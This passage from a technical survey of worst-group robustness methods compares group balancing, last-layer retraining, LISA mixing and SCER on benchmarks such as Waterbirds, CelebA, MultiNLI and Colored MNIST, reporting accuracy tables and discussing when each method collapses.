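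| Camelyon17 | 71.2% | 75.5% | 77.1% |
| FMoW | 34.2% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| RxRx1 | 26.5% | 24.4% | 31.9% |

The unrestricted rule came first each time, though its lead on Camelyon17 is well within the variation between runs. Yao and colleagues say each experimental batch in RxRx1 contains one sample of each class, so in-group mixing has hardly any partners to choose from. This may explain the unrestricted rule's large lead over in-group mixing on that dataset.

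### Group balancing and how it fails

With group balancing, the training objective on Waterbirds becomes the plain average of the losses in the four groups. There are three common ways to do it:

- Subsetting discards images until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images.
- Upsampling keeps all the images but draws each group equally often.
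- Upweighting draws images as usual but multiplies the loss on smaller groups.

Upsampling and upweighting have the same objective on average, but training can go differently. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested whether the collapse that LaBonte and colleagues saw when balancing classes also occurs when balancing groups. They found similar failures with a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, with three runs each. The ratios in the table compare the largest class or group with the smallest.

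| Dataset | Class ratio | Group ratio | Upsampling groups | Upweighting groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.3 | 62 | No collapse | Mild decline |
| CelebA | 5.7 | 52 | Collapse | Collapse |
| MultiNLI | 1.0 | 44 | No collapse | Collapse |
| CivilComments, four groups | 7.9 | 12 | Collapse | Collapse |

Overfitting to repeated examples cannot fully explain the collapses under group balancing. Performance hardly drops on Waterbirds, even though its groups are the most uneven, but it collapses on CivilComments, where they are the least uneven. With upsampling, the collapses follow the class ratio more closely than the group ratio, but four datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

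Hill and colleagues suggest that upweighting fails on MultiNLI because it gives too much weight to noisy minority examples. Large weights may also make training unstable. A batch of 32 sentence pairs usually contains none from the smallest MultiNLI group, and when one does appear, it has a very large effect on that training step.

Subsetting avoids the repetition. On Waterbirds, subsetting the groups worked well, although subsetting the classes had done harm. When LaBonte and colleagues discarded only part of the larger class in that dataset and then upsampled the smaller one, worst-group accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 79.9% for upsampling alone. They could choose how much to discard without group labels, using worst-class accuracy.

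Making groups exactly equal in size is not always best. Hill and colleagues varied the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, and on MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

### Balancing only the last layer

An approach that takes less compute is to train a network with ERM, then reset its last layer and retrain that layer on held-out data. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) does this with held-out data in which all groups are the same size.

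Hill and colleagues tried to explain why such retraining had seemed to help even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. They first suspected that the network maps each class's training examples close to a single point but would not do the same with new data. They found little sign of this when training ran for a normal length of time.

Group balance was the better explanation for the gains from retraining. Retraining brought large gains over ERM only when the held-out data were more balanced than the training data. Results after retraining also correlated strongly with those of ERM trained with the same group proportions (above 0.9 on average on Waterbirds and CivilComments).

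This fits the finding by Teney and colleagues that resampling can explain gains credited to mixing. Results also depend on how the held-out data are balanced. On CelebA, DFR worked better with subsetting than with upsampling or upweighting.

### A wider comparison from 2025

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares LISA, standard mixup and several kinds of balancing with its own method, SCER, which adds a penalty to group DRO. SCER averages each group's internal representations and uses the differences between these averages to estimate one direction for the spurious attribute and another for the label. The penalty discourages the classifier from relying on the spurious direction and encourages it to rely on the label direction.

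The results for the older methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift come from the 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues. The CivilComments and MultiNLI results, except for SCER's, carry the same mark and appear to come from there too. Park and colleagues ran every method themselves on Colored MNIST. The table shows worst-group accuracy, and a dash means the main comparison has no figure.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Colored MNIST (all new) |
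|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% | 82.6% | 63.7% | 66.8% | 30.9% |
| Standard mixup | 78.2% | 57.8% | 81.0% | – | – | 12.4% |
| Upsampling | 77.7% | 87.4% | 85.6% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 72.2% |
| Upweighting | 86.9% | 89.7% | 85.6% | – | – | 73.4% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 76.0% | 73.1% |
| DFR | 91.0% | 90.4% | 85.4% | – | – | 67.3% |
| LISA | 88.7% | 86.3% | 84.1% | 73.7% | 73.3% | 73.2% |
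| SCER | 91.2% | 91.4% | 86.7% | 74.0% | 76.8% | 73.6% |

Park and colleagues describe upsampling and upweighting as remedies for class imbalance, but on Colored MNIST they must have balanced the groups rather than the classes. The two classes are almost the same size, so balancing them could hardly have raised worst-group accuracy from 30.9% to over 72%.

LISA has no consistent advantage over balancing here. It beat upweighting by 1.8 points on Waterbirds but trailed it by 3.4 points on CelebA and 1.5 on MetaShift, and the two were practically equal on Colored MNIST. On CivilComments, LISA was only 0.4 points ahead of upsampling, though it had led upweighting by 3.4 points in its own paper.

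Small differences in this table are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Upsampling and upweighting have the same objective on average, yet they differ by 9.2 points on Waterbirds. Standard mixup also beats ERM by 9.1 points on that dataset, whereas Yao and colleagues found it 7.5 points worse. Mixing strength may be one reason, since the default α in the comparison is 0.2 and Yao and colleagues used 2.

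The new runs are more informative about what happens when exceptions become rare. Park and colleagues strengthened the link between colour and label in Colored MNIST in four steps:

| Images in which colour matches label | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of smallest group | 3,002 | 1,469 | 731 | 138 |
| ERM | 30.9% | 7.8% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Upsampling | 72.2% | 70.8% | 70.7% | 45.4% |
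| Group DRO | 73.1% | 72.7% | 70.7% | 38.7% |
| LISA | 73.2% | 72.9% | 71.4% | 10.2% |
| SCER | 73.6% | 73.0% | 72.8% | 56.0% |

LISA matched or slightly beat upsampling and group DRO up to 95%, then dropped almost to the level of ERM at 99%. Upsampling also became unreliable, with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, but it kept much more of its accuracy. One possible reason is that LISA trains only on mixtures, which almost never contain a clear exception, while upsampling repeats the exceptions unmixed.

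Rarity alone may not be enough to make mixing fail. Hwang and colleagues found that LISA's same-label mixing still clearly beat ERM on ten-digit Colored MNIST when only 0.5% of the images were exceptions. But they measured average accuracy on a balanced test set, and their data didn't have the 25% of wrong labels that Park and colleagues added. Those wrong labels may leave only about 100 useful exceptions among the 138 images in the smallest group.

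Park and colleagues also removed one group from the training data, so that one label appeared in only one colour. LISA scored 13.5% and upsampling 16.3%, both with standard deviations above 10 points, and ERM scored 9.7%. The training data had no examples of that label in another colour for cross-group mixing to use or for upsampling to repeat. Group DRO scored 44.1% and SCER 59.6%.
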